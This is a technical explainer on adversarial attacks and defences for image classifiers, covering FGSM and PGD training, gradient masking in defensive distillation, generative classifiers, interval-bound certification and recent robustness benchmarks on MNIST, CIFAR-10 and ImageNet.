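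The main practical cost is time. Forty attack steps and one weight update need 41 gradient computations per batch, where ordinary training needs one.

### FGSM training and PGD training

Goodfellow and colleagues generated their training examples with FGSM, the attack that takes the least computation. Their maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the old one, compared with a 40.9% error rate for the old network on examples made for the new one. The new network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence in its wrong answers. Training also reduced its error on clean digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

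Mądry and colleagues trained a network on 40-step PGD examples at ε = 0.3. The table gives its accuracy under several attacks with the same ε.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starting points | 89.3% |
| PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, 100 steps, 20 starts | 95.7% |

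The network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for the ordinarily trained version. Attacks not used in training, including the transferred ones, lowered its accuracy no further than PGD did. But its accuracy under attack was still falling as more steps and starting points were added, so the true figure is probably a little below 89.3%.

#### Why training on FGSM fails at large budgets

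At ε = 0.3, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD and did poorly even on clean digits. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified FGSM-attacked photographs more accurately (95.1%) than untouched ones (90.3%), but scored 0.0% under PGD. FGSM uses the true label to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and it produces such a limited set of changes that the network can learn to infer the label from the change, which researchers call label leaking.

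The small network that showed why PGD beats FGSM also shows how training can miss an attack. Its margin was

M = 0.2 − δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 0.8 · max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.25)

and FGSM at ε = 0.3 always raises both pixels by 0.3, where M = 0.03. Training can lift M at that point simply by increasing the hidden unit's weight. If the weight rises from 0.8 to 2, M there becomes 0.45, and the network looks safe. But a change of 0.25 to the first pixel alone leaves the unit off, so M is −0.05 whatever its weight, and the digit is still misclassified. PGD would have found such a point and put it into the training batch.

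When ε is below 0.125, the unit in this example never switches on, so FGSM finds the worst case. Mądry and colleagues similarly explain that FGSM can be good enough for training at small budgets because the loss is often close to linear there.

#### Why small networks collapse

Training against PGD also failed on networks that were too small. They ended up giving the same answer for every image, although the same designs could become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. A boundary that keeps whole boxes of images apart has to bend more than one that separates single points, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Such a network can then get a lower loss under attack by ignoring the image. If it gives each digit a probability of 10%, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. As Mądry and colleagues doubled the size of their networks, the loss on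 attacked digits fell.

### How a defence can appear to work

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed, seemed to give strong protection at almost no cost. It changes softmax by dividing the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before exponentiating them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training digit, again at T = 100.
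3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at T = 100.
4. Use the second network with ordinary softmax, at T = 1.

In the original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner showed that the drop was unrelated to robustness. To produce the same probabilities at T = 100, the second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large. The earlier image of a 7 had logits of 9, 4 and 3 for "7", "2" and "9", which would become 900, 400 and 300. At T = 1, the probability of "2" is then about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the input gradient usually does too. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

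This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoid the problem by using the gap between two logits. The attacks succeeded on every digit, and with a random target the average L2 change was 2.2, compared with 1.76 on the undefended network. The temperature had no visible effect on this distance.

Vanishing gradients don't explain every failed attack. The logit version of the saliency-map attack doesn't use softmax, but it also failed. It gives a change in the logit of a class with almost no chance of being predicted as much weight as a change in the largest logit, and larger logits make this flaw worse. FGSM still failed after the researchers divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, even when its gradients don't appear to vanish.

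### Checking for masked gradients

Some general warning signs have already come up, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. Several further checks need little extra code:

- **Inspect the gradients.** Count the digits whose input gradient is zero at every pixel. If there are many, attack the logit gap, or divide the logits by a constant before softmax.
- **Transfer an attack.** Make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and try them on the defended one, as Carlini and Wagner recommend. If they work better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is broken.
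- **Drop the gradients.** Schott and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack and finite-difference versions of the gradient attacks.
- **Replace missing derivatives.** A step such as rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Schott and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass and treats the rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass.
- **Spend more.** Add steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling.

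A fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to a particular one, especially where AutoAttack flags that its estimate of accuracy under attack may be too high.

Masking can also arise by accident. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained digit network with L2 attacks and found that fooling it usually took a change larger than 5. Schott and colleagues attacked the same network and found that the median change needed to fool it was 9.0 with DeepFool, 4.8 with an iterative gradient attack, and only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients.

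### What is peculiar about MNIST

The network's first layer probably causes those misleading gradients. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of its 32 filters had any effect, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales each pixel value x, and with the rectifier it computes max(0, αx − β) for two constants α and β. Adversarial training had thus taught the network to set pixels below a threshold to 0. If α = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a blank pixel still gives 0 after an attacker raises it to 0.3. A pixel well below the threshold also has a derivative of zero, so a gradient attack can't detect that a large change to that pixel would matter.

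Thresholding helps because nearly all MNIST pixels are blank or fully inked. Schott and colleagues tested thresholding by itself, using a convolutional network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across the midpoint only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and only about 6% of MNIST pixels do. The network kept 64% accuracy under attack without adversarial training.

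Mądry and colleagues had less success when they built the features of their robust network into a new one by hand. PGD fooled the new network on every test digit, possibly because a rectifier removes only changes to the background. With α = 2 and β = 1, lowering a fully inked pixel from 1 to 0.7 still cuts the filter's output from 1 to 0.4, whereas rounding would restore the pixel to 1. Whatever the reason, the learned network's robustness depends on more than a threshold.

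Schott and colleagues compared five networks under three norms. The table shows each network's accuracy after all the attacks they ran for each norm.

| Network | Clean | L∞ ≤ 0.3 | L2 ≤ 1.5 | 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained at L∞ 0.3 | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
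| Generative classifier with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network's resistance is largely limited to the norm it was trained on. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets an attacker turn two pixels from blank to full ink, a change of length 1.41, and training at L∞ 0.3 never includes changes like that. Attackers who could change pixels completely needed to change a median of 4 to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with 9 for the standard one. The L∞ result also depends on the budget. Accuracy drops sharply just beyond 0.3, and at 0.35 the generative classifier with rounding would have done much better.

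Rounding can also amplify small changes. A grey pixel at 0.45 rounds to blank, but adding 0.05 makes it round to fully inked. This may be why the median L2 change that fooled the rounding network was 0.9, compared with 1.1 for the standard network.

None of this carries over easily to photographs, where most pixels have intermediate values and rounding would destroy much of the picture. Digits also seem easier to defend for other reasons. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) trained three network designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from the same random weights and enlarging the digits to the photographs' size. Without any defence, the MNIST networks kept a larger share of their accuracy than the CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM at budgets up to 0.3. The researchers then blended each digit with a photograph, trained networks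 to name one or the other, and concluded that both the images and the task affect robustness. They ran no stronger attack, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Classifying digits by redrawing them

The generative classifier in the table works differently from an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, one on the images of each digit. Each one includes a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a drawing of its digit. To classify an image x, the program looks for the best drawing that each generator can make of it:

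score for digit c = maximum over z of ( −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − penalty for an unusual z )

The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score. The search starts from the best of 8,000 random lists and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The researchers call the method analysis by synthesis.

Such scores can change only gradually. Suppose the best "7" is at an L2 distance of 4 from the image and the best "2" is at a distance of 7, and ignore the penalty. A change of length 1 can increase the first distance to at most 5 and reduce the second to no less than 6. The order can't reverse until the change reaches 1.5, half the gap. Schott and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate that an average digit withstands any L2 change shorter than 0.69. The estimate assumes that the search finds the best possible drawing, an assumption they consider very nearly true.

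The classifier was by far the hardest to fool under the L2 norm, requiring a median change of 2.3, and the altered digits often looked halfway between two classes to a person. It also gave no confident answers for images of noise, while the standard and PGD-trained networks did. But it kept only 8% accuracy at L∞ 0.3, where small changes to many pixels add up to a large L2 change. Rounding the pixels raised that accuracy to 77% but cut accuracy under L2 attacks from 80% to 39%.

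Even the good figures may overstate the classifier's resistance. The search for z prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients, which the researchers acknowledge might give the classifier an unfair advantage. They designed an attack for it that moves the image towards the best drawing of another digit, but a stronger attack may exist. The method is also slow and hard to extend. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on clean photographs.

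### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks can't provide.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it and carries these ranges through the network. For a layer with weights W, the midpoint of the output range is the layer's output at the midpoint of the input range. The half-width of the output range is the input half-width multiplied by |W|, the absolute values of the weights. A rectifier then raises any negative end of a range to zero.

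Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, and two hidden units:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

The margin of the correct digit over its only rival is M = 2a − b. With ε = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Middle | Half-width | Range before rectifier | Range after rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

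The margin M is smallest when a is as low as possible and b is as high as possible, so M is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. M is always positive, so the answer is certain to stay correct.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a and b can both be 0.3, which would require the first pixel to be 0.6 and 0.8 at the same time. The true minimum of M is 0.5. Interval bounds can prove this image safe for any ε below 0.15, but no attack succeeds until ε reaches 0.225. Between those two values, the network is robust on this image, but this method can't prove it.

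In a deep network such gaps grow from layer to layer, so for an ordinary network the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoided this by training on the bounds themselves. The loss uses the worst logits that the intervals allow, and with a suitable training schedule the network adapts until its bounds are tight. This gave the best certified results of its time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

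More exact methods split the problem into cases and can close the gap, but the general problem is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying one method's networks for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 took 1,311 hours. They also found that certified networks generally perform far worse on clean images, and that progress has stalled at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training is still among the best methods when clean accuracy matters most. Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images gave worse results in every comparison Kaulen and colleagues made.

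### When the digit changes and the answer doesn't

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, which is useful only if the image still shows the same digit. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, L∞ changes of 0.3 or 0.4 sometimes made people read a different digit.

The researchers tried such images on a network trained by Zhang and colleagues, which had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. On 100 images that a program had altered within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it concerns the labels of the original digits, and people no longer see those digits in many of the altered images.

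Other defences had the same problem. On altered images for which people had changed their answer, a standard network's label matched the new answer 33% of the time at a budget of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. Schott and colleagues' generative classifier with rounding matched it 0% and 8% of the time, and a network PGD-trained at 0.3 matched it 0% of the time at that budget. These percentages come from small numbers of images, but every defended network did worse than the standard one. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD at increasing budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

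Such networks can still score well on the test set because MNIST contains centred, tidy digits and nothing like the altered ones. Some patterns predict the label in this data set and resist large changes, yet have little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of pixels with a value above 0.5 helps to pick out 8s in MNIST, and an L∞ change of 0.4 can't affect it much. Networks agreed with people more often when the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits a little, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

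This failure is a strong argument against raising the MNIST budget beyond 0.3 to get more impressive results, but a weaker one against small budgets, because few changes that small can turn one digit into another.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On MNIST, the PGD-trained network kept 88% accuracy under Schott and colleagues' attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues' certificate guarantees a comparable accuracy of at least 87% at that budget, because it covers every change within 0.4. These figures date from 2018 and 2019. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives 95.7% as the best certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and reports about 95.4% for its own network. However, its budgets appear to be L2 distances, which would make the task far easier.

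The RobustBench ranking covers photographs and has no list for MNIST. *VanillaBench* read off its leading models in July 2026, with accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

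Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The current leader loses less accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. However, the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and the budgets are small. On the 0-to-1 scale, 8/255 is 0.031 and 4/255 is 0.016, about a tenth and a twentieth of the usual MNIST budget.

Robust models also lose more clean accuracy on photographs than on digits. The leading robust model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model, and the one for ImageNet is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When *VanillaBench* compared robust models with standard ones of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.
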